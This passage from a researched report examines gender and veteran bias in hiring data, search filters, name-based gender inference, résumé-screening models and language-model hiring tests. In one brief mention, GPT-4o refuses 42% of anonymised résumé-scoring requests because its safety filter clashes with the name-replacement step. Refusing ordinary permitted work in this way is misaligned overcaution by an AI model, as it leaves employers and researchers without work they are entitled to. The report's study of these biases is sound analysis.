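The benchmark also defines its outcome, employment, too narrowly. It counts people as employed only if their employment code is 1, "Civilian employed, at work". Members of the armed forces have codes 4 and 5, so they count as not employed, as do civilians who have a job but are away from work. A model that learned from these data that active-duty soldiers never have jobs would match the benchmark's labels, even though soldiers are employed in the ordinary sense of the word. A hiring model would have a similar problem if its "not hired" category included applicants who turned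 down an offer.

Merging outcomes can also affect men and women differently. UCI Adult, an older and very popular benchmark, is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in data from 1994. In the data, 76% of all people and 89% of women earned less than this amount. A model could therefore be right about 89% of the women by predicting a low income for all of them. Ding and colleagues found that a standard logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall. The accuracy for women is higher mostly because the $50,000 threshold makes their outcomes easier to guess. When the researchers moved the threshold, the measured unfairness and the effects of methods for reducing it changed substantially.

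Few fairness studies examine veterans. Simson, Fabris and Kern compiled a table of protected attributes from international human rights documents and from US and European law, and they acknowledge that it omits veteran status. When ABCFair uses the ACSEmployment data, it treats sex, age, marital status, race and disability as protected attributes, and military service as an ordinary input.

### A dataset that cannot separate women from men

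The German Credit data contain 1,000 loans from the 1970s, of which borrowers repaid 700 as agreed. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites a survey of fairness research in which this dataset is the third most commonly used. Many researchers have used it to test whether a model treats women and men equally, but the data can't show this.

The original German credit dataset has no separate field for sex. It has one for "personal status and sex", in which each code stands for a combination such as "male: divorced/separated". The original documentation from the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists code 2 as female. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the data back to German-language sources and found severe errors in that documentation. In the repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), women who were not single share code 2 with single men, so the code doesn't show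 a person's sex. Widowed women don't clearly belong to any of the listed categories.

Researchers who followed the original labels therefore counted single men as women. No later calculation can separate the two groups, because they were merged before the researchers received the data. A program might use other fields to guess which borrowers with code 2 were women, but a fairness test would then depend on the accuracy of those guesses.

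The error has persisted since it was corrected. Simson, Fabris and Kern found that 10 of 22 papers using the data reported extracting sex or gender from this field. The fairml software package, described in R Documentation's *german.credit {fairml}*, includes a ready-made "Gender" column, which its makers created by dropping marital status from each label. A researcher who downloads the package sees only "Male" and "Female", with no sign that the original code mixed the two. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) used the same approach more than six years after the correction, on the grounds that earlier work had done so.

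Accurate codes can also lead to conflicting results if researchers merge them differently. Simson, Fabris and Kern looked at nine papers that used records of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales. Between them, the papers used seven combinations of data version, protected attribute and way of grouping that attribute, including three ways of splitting age into two groups. The three researchers trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them.

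Rankings by predictive performance were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). Rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a model can be fair to older customers and unfair to unmarried ones. But a company that asks two vendors for their fairest model could get different answers just because the vendors used different ages to separate "young" from "old".

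## Search filters that guess gender and veteran status

Recruiters often search for people who have never applied to their company and so have never seen its demographic questions, which leaves the software with no recorded answer to encode. Some search tools instead use an inferred attribute, a demographic label that software guesses from a name, profile or other data.

SeekOut sells a search engine for finding job candidates, with filters for women, Black people, Hispanic people, Asian people and veterans. A recruiter ticks a box beside the search results, and the software shows only profiles with that label. According to SeekOut's *Diversity Filters*, the filter for women works worldwide, while the one for veterans covers only the United States. Large customers can have filters removed or order new ones, such as one for people with disabilities. US law restricts what employers may ask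 applicants about disability before a job offer, but a disability filter would let a recruiter guess who has one without asking.

SeekOut produces the labels with classifiers, programs that sort people into categories. It trains them on labeled profiles, using names, education, group memberships and the wording of the profile. The classifier for women uses more than a million names along with other details. SeekOut contrasts this with the older method of searching for the 50 most common female names in the United States, which finds mostly white women.

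When a recruiter looking for female veterans ticks both boxes in SeekOut, the default search shows people with either label. A separate switch limits the results to people with both. Suppose 100,000 profiles include 48,000 women and 6,000 veterans, 900 of whom are women. If every label were correct, the default search would show 53,100 people, and turning on the switch would reduce that to 900.

SeekOut also has a mode that hides names, photos and other identifying details to reduce bias. If the recruiter has already filtered for women, hiding the names no longer conceals the candidates' gender.

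### What 90% precision and recall mean

SeekOut reports that its classifiers have precision and recall above 90%. Precision is the share of people given a label who belong to the group. Recall is the share of the group that the software finds.

If precision and recall are both exactly 90%, the software finds 5,400 of the 6,000 veterans among 100,000 profiles and misses 600. Those 5,400 are 90% of everyone with the label, so the software labels 6,000 people as veterans, 600 of them wrongly. An analyst who only counted the labels would get the right total despite 1,200 individual errors. A recruiter who contacted everyone with the label would write to 600 non-veterans and miss 600 veterans.

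Precision also depends on how common the group is in the test data. Suppose SeekOut had measured its 90% on a test set that was half veterans. The table applies the same error rates to the real pool.

| | Test set | Real pool |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Other people | 1,000 | 94,000 |
| Veterans labelled as veterans | 900 | 5,400 |
| Other people labelled as veterans | 100 | 9,400 |
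| Precision | 90% | 36% |

Recall is 90% in both columns, but precision falls because the real pool has far more non-veterans for the software to mislabel. The general formula is:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is recall, b is the group's share of the pool, and f is the share of people outside the group whom the software wrongly places in it. To reach 90% precision in a pool that is 6% veterans, the software could mislabel only about 0.6% of non-veterans.

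SeekOut gives one figure for all its classifiers and doesn't describe the test data, so the veteran filter's precision could be inside or outside this range. The 36% is only an illustration. Most civilians' profiles mention no military service, which should make it fairly easy to avoid labelling them as veterans.

This is less of a problem for the filter for women when half the pool is women, because the error rates in the table would still give 90% precision. In an occupation where 10% of people are women, precision would fall to 50%. Recruiters who want more women have the most reason to use the filter in such occupations.

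Interpreting a precision figure also requires an agreed definition of the group. Denise's profile mentions the Army Reserve, so a classifier might well label her a veteran, although she isn't a protected veteran. SeekOut's documentation doesn't define "veteran", so a customer can't tell whether the company would count that label as an error.

### What a name cannot show

Tools that guess gender from names usually start with a reference list, such as US birth records, and calculate what share of the people with each name are women. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of a list in which 77% of people called Leslie are women. A tool that picks the likelier gender labels every Leslie a woman and mislabels the other 23%. As with merged categories, neither a longer list nor further calculation can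 recover information about gender that the name doesn't contain.

These tools cannot label anyone as non-binary, because the records behind them list people only as male or female. Robin refused to answer the gender question, but that has no effect on a label based on a public profile. A filter for women will either include Robin as a woman or exclude Robin along with the men.

A name is even weaker evidence of veteran status than of gender. It may suggest a person's sex and approximate age, which correlate with military service, but a useful classifier has to rely on the rest of the profile. Veterans who leave their service off their profiles are therefore hard to find.

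To find out whose gender software gets wrong most often, Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, then compared their answers with the guesses of four tools. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of people overall, but wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men. It misclassified 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men.

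The same tool misclassified all 139 non-binary people and 57% of transgender people. Of the transgender people it misclassified, 92% were also non-binary. Most of those errors therefore occurred because the tool has no non-binary category, and they would remain even if it classified every man and woman correctly.

A newer test found similar differences outside universities. In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) used the names and self-reported genders of 11,999 runners who finished 2025 marathons in cities including New York, Berlin, Shanghai and Tokyo. The table gives results for three tools that were not given the runners' countries. The regional errors include the few names a tool could not classify.

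| Tool | Women read as men | Men read as women | Errors for European runners | Errors for Asian runners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |

For Chinese runners, the error rates ranged from 23% to 28%. Many Chinese given names are given to both men and women. In other cases, a mostly male name and a mostly female name are written with different Chinese characters but spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. The tool receives only the Latin spelling, so it can't tell the two names apart.

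A vendor could set its software to label people only when the confidence score is high. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's guesses with at least 90% confidence, the error rate among the remaining names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. But this left about 21% of the runners unlabeled, and a search filter for women would miss any women in that group.

SeekOut's classifiers use more than names and may do better than these tools. A women's college or a sorority on a profile can identify someone called Leslie as a woman. But the classifiers gain little from profiles without such clues, such as that of a Chinese woman who lists only engineering jobs.

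Lockhart and colleagues recommend estimating totals from the probabilities instead of turning them into labels. A hundred people named Leslie would count as 77 women and 23 men, which is about right if the reference list suits the population. A recruiter choosing individuals can't use this method, because a search must either include or exclude each person.

### Gender and rank without a filter

Recruiters who don't use a gender filter can still get results that favour one sex. Chen and colleagues (2018) ran an early large test of the job sites Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, published as *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 cities and collected up to 1,000 candidates per search, about 850,000 results in all.

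The researchers then fitted models that predicted a candidate's rank from profile details, such as job title, skills, education and experience, and from an estimated probability that the candidate was a man. In all 12 versions of the analysis, men ranked slightly higher than women with similar profiles, and in 11 the difference was too large to attribute easily to chance.

The models predicted the base-2 logarithm of rank, so a coefficient of c multiplies the rank by 2 to the power c. For Indeed's top 100, the coefficient for being a man was −0.042, which multiplies the rank by 0.971. If a woman ranked 50th, a similar man would rank between 48th and 49th. Across the 12 versions, men ranked between 0.8% and 4.8% closer to the top.

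Before Chen and colleagues took the profiles into account, men ranked 38 places higher than women on average in CareerBuilder's top 1,000. The gap shrank to less than one place when they compared only men and women who matched closely on job title, city, education, experience and other details.

The study can't show why the small gaps remained. The sites might have used gender or something correlated with it that the researchers couldn't observe, such as how recruiters had responded to similar candidates. A difference of one or two places would seldom decide whether someone got a job, though it could matter at the bottom of a page if recruiters stopped reading there.

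### When a fair ranking relies on guesses

Companies can try to correct a skewed ranking by reordering it, but the software then needs a group label for each candidate. In 2019, LinkedIn published several reordering algorithms designed to give each group about the same share of the top places as it has in the whole pool. If women are 20% of the candidates, the first ten places should include at least two women.

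If the software mistakes two high-scoring men for women, they may fill both places, and the list then satisfies the rule even though the top ten includes no women.

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson tested how much such errors matter. They gave one of LinkedIn's algorithms race and gender labels from five inference tools, four based on names and one on photographs. They applied it to ranked lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 founders of US startups and 1,115 equestrian athletes. For comparison, they also ran the algorithm with self-reported gender and with race as judged by people looking at the photographs.

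With the better labels, the algorithm made representation more even, as intended. With guessed labels, the results varied:

- For the chess players, the reordered lists were much less fair than with the better labels, and one combination of tools produced a list less fair than the original. Some tools mistook high-scoring men for women, so the algorithm moved real women up by less than it should have.
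- The founders' list was fairly balanced to begin with. All five people whom the tools labelled as Hispanic men were in fact white or Asian, so the correction meant for Hispanic men went to others.
- The equestrian lists improved on average, but most of the tools often confused Asian men with white men, and Asian men remained under-represented.

A standard measure of ranking quality, based on whether high-scoring people are still near the top, hardly changed. A company that monitored only ranking quality would not notice that its correction had failed.

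Many of the groups were small, so a few errors could decide which one was disadvantaged. The lists also contained no job applicants, so the results for particular groups are weak evidence about hiring. But the underlying problem would arise in any search tool that reserves places according to guessed labels. The researchers advise against using such labels in fair-ranking algorithms unless they are extremely accurate.

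Ghosh and colleagues described their chosen algorithm as the one LinkedIn used, but according to Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, LinkedIn deployed a simpler one from the same set. LinkedIn reported that before the change, the less well represented gender's share of the top 100 was typically about 23% below its share of the pool. Afterwards it was about 1% below.

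Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's search without the company's permission between December 2024 and May 2025. They used a cheaper version of its recruiting product and collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. In nearly every search for which they had the full results, women made up a smaller share of the first page, which shows 25 candidates, than of the whole list. The gap had almost disappeared by about rank 75 to 100, but through the first 100 places it was still significantly larger than LinkedIn had reported.

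Women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 when the researchers repeated searches on later days.

The audit suggests that LinkedIn's correction doesn't fully work near the top of the results, where recruiters look first. It is weaker evidence that the correction works further down, because some searches returned fewer than 200 people. As more of a short list is included in the top places, the share of women in those places has to approach their share of the whole list, whether or not the correction works.

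The auditors also had to guess gender, mainly from first names. Their labels matched the judgments of two of the researchers for 95% of 5,700 profiles, but the researchers relied on names and photographs, not on what the candidates had reported. Random errors would usually make a real gap look smaller. If the tools mislabel particular groups, such as women with Chinese names, the effect is harder to predict.

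### Why US law treats the two filters differently

A filter for women carries a much greater legal risk than a filter for veterans. Title VII forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by sex, and it protects men and women equally. The EEOC's *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025), issued jointly with the Justice Department, lists "selection for interviews (including placement on candidate slates)" among its examples of possible discrimination related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. It also lists potential applicants among the people Title VII protects, which matters because the people in a SeekOut search have not applied.

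A longer document published the same day, the EEOC's *What You Should Know About DEI-Related Discrimination at Work*, also lists exclusion from a candidate pool as a possible form of discrimination. An employer can break the law even if sex was only one factor in its decision, and an interest in diversity is not a defence. Employers can also be liable for what their recruiters and staffing agencies do.

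Neither document mentions search software, but how they apply to it seems clear. A recruiter who ticks "Women" and contacts only the people in the results has excluded men because of their sex. Looking at a chart of how many women a search has found is closer to monitoring, since it selects nobody, but in SeekOut, clicking a section of that chart applies the filter.

Paretti (2025), writing for the law firm Littler, notes that the EEOC's head can issue documents of this kind without a vote of the commission. They apply existing policy and don't create new rules, but employers can't dismiss them on that ground, because Title VII itself bans sex discrimination.

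Two narrow exceptions remain for preferences based on sex. An employer may consider sex where it is "reasonably necessary" to the normal operation of the business, as it might be when casting an actress. The Supreme Court also allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which concerned race, and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which concerned sex. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) explains that this did not reverse the court's decisions. Employers can still rely on those decisions, though no longer on the guidelines.

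Title VII doesn't list veteran status as a protected characteristic, so preferring veterans is not in itself discrimination under that law. The legal difficulty is the preference's effect on women. Title VII makes an exception for preferences that federal, state or local laws give veterans (U.S. Code, *Veterans' special rights or preference*, 2024), so women can't use it to challenge a preference like the one in *Feeney*.

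The exception doesn't cover preferences that employers create themselves, according to the EEOC's *Policy Guidance on Veterans' Preference Under Title VII* (1990). In 1977, a federal court ruled against the Veterans Administration for appointing only veterans to its appeals board, because no statute required this and the rule excluded many women. The EEOC also rejected a 10% bonus on test scores that an elevator company and two unions gave to Vietnam-era veterans.

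Employers can defend a voluntary preference for veterans by showing from their own applicant figures that it doesn't harm women, or by showing that the job justifies it. Those defenses aren't available for a preference for women.

| Filter | Position under Title VII | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Intentional discrimination by sex | A narrow occupational exception or a valid affirmative action plan |
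| Veterans, where a law grants the preference | Exempt | The law itself, if the employer applies it equally to men and women |
| Veterans, on the employer's own initiative | Open to challenge if it screens out far more women than men | No such effect, or a sufficient business reason |

Women were 4.4% of veterans when the EEOC wrote its 1990 guidance. Their share has nearly tripled, but an accurate "veterans only" filter applied to today's labour force would still have an impact ratio of 0.20 for women, as calculated earlier. An employer would struggle to show from national figures that the filter doesn't harm women.

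Federal contractors can also cite their duty to recruit protected veterans. A search filter identifies that group poorly, because a public profile may mention the Army but seldom includes a disability rating or the type of discharge.

Errors in the labels can also make a veteran filter look fairer to women. Suppose the software correctly labels 90% of veterans and mislabels 10% of non-veterans as veterans, with the same error rates for both sexes. In the current labour force, it would select 16.3% of men and 11.2% of women, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.69. The ratio would rise only because the software mistook civilians for veterans. These civilians would make up most of the results, so the employer would find it harder to argue that the job required military experience.

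## Screening by résumé text when the coded fields are removed

A program can favour one sex without a gender filter or field, because the rest of a résumé contains clues to the applicant's sex. This fault in Amazon's résumé-ranking model became public in 2018. According to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the model had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) explains that gender was not one of the model's inputs. The model had learned from past hiring data, in which men were more likely to be hired and to use words such as "executed" and "captured".

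Words like these are proxies. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) gives other examples. A voice in a recorded interview can reveal sex, and the languages on a CV can suggest a family's origins. The table lists clues that might remain after an employer deletes an applicant's name and both coded fields.

| Text on the résumé | What it may suggest |
|---|---|
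| "Sergeant, Army Reserve" | Military service and, because most soldiers are men, a male applicant |
| A women's college or a sorority | A female applicant |
| Two years without a job | Childcare, illness, study or a spouse's military posting |
| The name of a naval base or an infantry unit | Military service |

If Denise's résumé says she is a sergeant, the word correctly reveals her military service but wrongly suggests that she is a man. Sergeants have usually supervised people, so an employer who deletes the word to hide her sex and service also deletes a qualification.

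### How a text model scores a résumé

The screening model that Parasurama and Sedoc built at New York University works in five steps:

1. The program takes the résumé text and adds a short description of the job, including its title, location and required skills.
2. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The model learns these numbers from text, so no programmer has to choose an encoding for "sergeant".
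4. A neural network combines the vectors, taking account of the context in which each word appears.
5. The network produces an estimate of how likely the employer is to contact the applicant.

The researchers trained the network on past applications with known outcomes, adjusting it to bring its estimates closer to those outcomes. If recruiters preferred men, wording more common on men's résumés will tend to raise the estimate.

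A logistic regression with a weight for each word makes the effect easier to see. If an applicant's weights add up to t, the estimate is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

An applicant whose weights add up to 0 has an estimated 50% chance. If "women's" has a weight of −0.4 and the other added words have a weight of 0, adding "captain, women's chess club" to the résumé lowers the estimate to 40%. The model has reproduced part of the recruiters' preference without a gender column.

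Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text instead of a single probability. An employer gives the model a résumé and an instruction, and it returns a score, a salary or a "yes" or "no". Employers usually haven't trained the model on their own past decisions, so any bias comes mostly from its general training.

### What it takes to hide an applicant's sex

Parasurama and Sedoc had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms, and each applicant's self-reported gender. They paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar education, experience and skills, so that a model couldn't infer gender from occupation. They then removed more and more text and used AUC to measure how well a model could still predict gender (0.5 is no better than chance).

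| Text removed | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the next 30,000 | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird, a neural network for long documents, predicted gender from the same text better than word counts did, probably because it can also use context and style. The words it associated with men included "forklift", "scout" and "sergeant", and those it associated with women included "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", a women's college. Many clues are far less obvious, such as the adverbs that best predicted a man ("safely") and a woman ("early").

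The researchers could remove enough text to lower the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without making their screening model worse at predicting which applicants the firms had contacted. Removing more text made the screening model worse, and it was useless by the time gender was almost completely hidden.

The researchers did not retrain the gender model after each of the later removals. A retrained model might have found other clues, so gender was probably less well hidden than the 0.54 suggests. The screening model's loss in accuracy may also be smaller than it appears. The researchers judged that model by how well it predicted the firms' own decisions, and if those decisions were biased, removing the bias would make the model look less accurate.

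A more selective method, which finds a masculine–feminine scale within a set of word vectors and removes it, only lowered the AUC of a simpler model from 0.68 to 0.67. In *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2022) suggest that this is because the words that predict an applicant's gender have little to do with that scale. For example, men in the sample used "safely" more than women did, though it is not a masculine word.

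### Women who write like men

A model can also treat women differently from one another, depending on how closely their writing resembles men's. *Are You Man Enough?* (2021) calls this societal norm bias. The study used 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. One model predicted each person's occupation from the text. A second estimated whether the biography was about a "she" or a "he", and the researchers used its estimate to measure how feminine the writing was. For 600 words that people had rated as masculine or feminine, the second model's weights correlated fairly well with the ratings (0.76).

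For each occupation, the researchers then calculated a correlation among the women only:

r = correlation between the predicted chance of "she" and the predicted chance of the occupation

If writing style made no difference, r would be 0. In male-dominated occupations, r was negative, so the model was more confident that a woman belonged in one if her biography read like a man's. The effect tended to be stronger in occupations with a higher share of men.

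Corrections based on gender categories can leave this bias in place. In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job as a surgeon, and half of the women write in the style typical of male surgeons. The model selects 40 men and 20 women. The employer then lowers the passing score for women until 40 of them pass, 30 who write in the masculine style and 10 who don't. The impact ratio between the sexes is now 1, but women who write in the masculine style are three times as likely to pass as other women, because lowering the score for all women doesn't change how the model ranks them.

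In the study, corrections of this kind completely closed the measured gap between the sexes but did not change r. Changing how the model learned worked better in some cases. With one type of model, the best method roughly halved the overall measure of societal norm bias, from 0.046 to 0.022, but accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. With another type, training separate models for women and men made no difference. The evidence comes from biographies, not job applications, and the main analysis excluded people whose biographies used neither "she" nor "he".

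### Language models give conflicting results

Recent tests of language models, like earlier experiments on employers, use matched résumés with different signs of sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that most models released since 2024 slightly favour women when choosing whom to interview. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference in scores for Japanese résumés. But the models tested in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) suggested higher salaries for men.

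| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models, each with 48,048 pairs of invented applicants for real US job postings | One model from 2023 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80, and two had no clear preference |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five models scoring 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under different names | Women scored 0.16 points higher on average |
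| Keita and colleagues | Five models estimating salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Men's salaries were 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

These averages are small, but they understate how often a name changes the decision. The 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so the name changed the decision in 5.4% of pairs, nearly three times the net gap. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with sex, since a model can treat two names differently for no clear reason.

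Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better caused it. They didn't test this explanation, and they included only one model from the older generation. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

The type of decision may explain part of the conflict. A DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points in Gao's interview test, while a DeepSeek model (possibly a different version) gave men higher salaries in Keita's study. An employer who used one tool to choose interviewees and another to set pay could favour women at the first step and men at the second. On a salary of $60,000, Keita's gaps would amount to about $590 to $1,690 a year.

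Gao changed only the names on the résumés, whereas Keita's résumés also used wording typical of how people describe each sex. One candidate appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". In a follow-up test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues measured the effect of the wording separately from that of the name, title and pronouns. They tested four models, each in the role of a regular recruiter and of a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the salary in all eight cases. A man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Deleting names would therefore not remove the effect of the wording.

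Not all recent work finds a preference for women in selection. Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) found significant discrimination by some systems in simulated résumé screening, especially against Black men. Keita and colleagues report that Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study of three models found a preference for women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

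### Instructions and anonymous résumés

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this in Japanese and found no meaningful reduction in bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions. The instructions worked well in simple tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of women and Black candidates. Gender gaps were generally smaller than race gaps.

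Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which one model changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex. One résumé was for an IT specialist with a military background. The model accepted it under the name "Tamika Williams", citing military "discipline and reliability", but rejected it under the name "Todd Baker", partly on the grounds that a military background might not suit a technology company. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

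That example doesn't show how the model treats veterans, because both versions had the same military career. Tests that vary military service are scarce. Keita and colleagues compare the designs of nine earlier studies with their own, and military service isn't listed among the details that changed in any of the ten. Researchers could give a model résumés like those that Kleykamp sent to human employers, and add résumés for reservists like Denise to see whether the model treats part-time service differently.

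Hoffstedde and colleagues eliminated nearly all of the gap by removing names before the model read the résumés, but this was bound to happen because their paired résumés differed only in the name. Real résumés contain the other clues that Parasurama and Sedoc found. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a single line listing languages changed how four models ranked otherwise identical anonymous résumés. Anonymising also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in the Japanese tests, because the program that replaced the names clashed with the model's safety filter.

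### Removing gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using gender and race by changing their internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. They gave the model many short texts about men and women, averaged the activations for each sex, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which texts about men and women tend to lie at opposite ends.

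They then moved every new text to the midpoint of that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the gender direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is the text's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the male and female averages. If texts about men average 3 and texts about women average −1, the midpoint is 1, so résumés at 2.6 and −0.4 both move to 1. Nothing else in the activations changes. The researchers repeated this for every token at every layer of the model, and did the same for race.

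On four models whose internal numbers are public, the method reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. The models had also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni networks of historically Black colleges, a subtler clue to race. The method reduced that preference too, using the race direction the researchers had found from other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

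The method can also change the overall acceptance rate. In the realistic test, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the change and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point increase. If two equally large groups have acceptance rates 12 points apart, moving both to the same rate somewhere in between changes the average by at most 6 points, so the method must also have made this model less strict.

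The calculation still depends on two categories, because it uses one average for men and another for women. A text about a non-binary person also has a position on the line between them, and the method moves it to the midpoint like any other. But such texts may differ from those about men and women in another direction, which the method doesn't change. Three averages generally form a triangle, so neutralising the differences among three groups requires adjusting along two directions. The model could therefore treat men and women equally and still penalise Robin for writing "they/them". Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they didn't test non-binary identities and suggest removing several directions at once.

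Most employers couldn't use the method because the companies behind models such as GPT-4o and Claude don't give customers access to the models' internal numbers. Equal hiring rates also wouldn't prove that a model ignores sex. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the internal signals that influenced those rates did.

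### Recruiters and software together

Employers can usually use both software and recruiters. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied this combination at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and the results hide names, photos and gender. Before they search, a text model recommends 100 candidates whose CVs match the job advertisement, a list recruiters can use or skip.

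Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of women contacted by the share of men contacted, so a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be contacted. For CVs without a recorded gender, they guessed the gender from the first name.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations from the software, with no human review | 0.70 |
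| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.88 |

Human review improved on the software's choices. In jobs where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters using the list are fairer than recruiters alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the 0.85 and the 0.81 for recruiters alone come from different kinds of jobs.

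The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with people qualified for each job. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, the ratio could be below 1 even if every recruiter ignored gender. When the researchers compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, women were still less likely than men to be contacted in about 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians but 1.39 for senior executives. Averages over many jobs can hide such opposite patterns, as Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* also warns in its analysis of real hiring recommendations.

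### Rules that reject applicants automatically

An employer can also attach a rule to a score or an answer. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the campaign group set up such rules on Talenteria, a recruitment platform. Applicants who scored below 6 out of 10 went to a "reject" folder, those between 6 and 9 to "interview", and those above 9 to "offer". The group could also mark a question as a "knockout", which meant an unsatisfactory answer could disqualify the applicant.

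A threshold like this is only as reliable as the score. In January and February 2026, Privacy International submitted identical CVs to identical job listings on Talenteria and another platform, Manatal. *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that the scores varied on both, and that on Talenteria they sometimes varied enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The group didn't vary gender or military service, but if the same CV can score 5.8 one day and 6.2 the next, a test that does vary them can't reveal bias from a single pair of applicants.

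Both platforms also gave higher scores to résumés written by ChatGPT than to those written by the applicants, although the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. Researchers at the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) have found that language models may be biased toward résumés generated by the same model. That could have happened at Talenteria, which uses OpenAI's technology for some screening. But ChatGPT had borrowed wording from the job listings, so keyword matching could explain the result equally well.

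Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and does not replace them. It also told the group that knockout questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country. Employers can use similar rules for less clear-cut matters, including gaps in employment. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, drew attention to such rules and listed veterans among the capable people hiring systems overlook.

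A gap rule subtracts the end date of one job from the start date of the next and rejects anyone whose gap exceeds a limit, such as six months. Someone who leaves the Navy in June and starts a civilian job in January would fail. So might a reservist whose months of initial training don't appear as a job. If the software doesn't recognise a military post as employment, it counts four years of service as a gap. The same rule applies to women who have taken time off to raise children.

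A keyword search for "supply chain" may miss a veteran who did similar work as a "unit supply specialist", because the program compares words rather than duties. A text model might detect the similarity, so replacing keywords with a model could help veterans even though it creates new risks of bias.

An audit by sex could miss how a rule about employment gaps affects veterans, just as it could miss a filter that rejects every veteran. Good evidence on how many veterans such gap rules exclude is hard to find.

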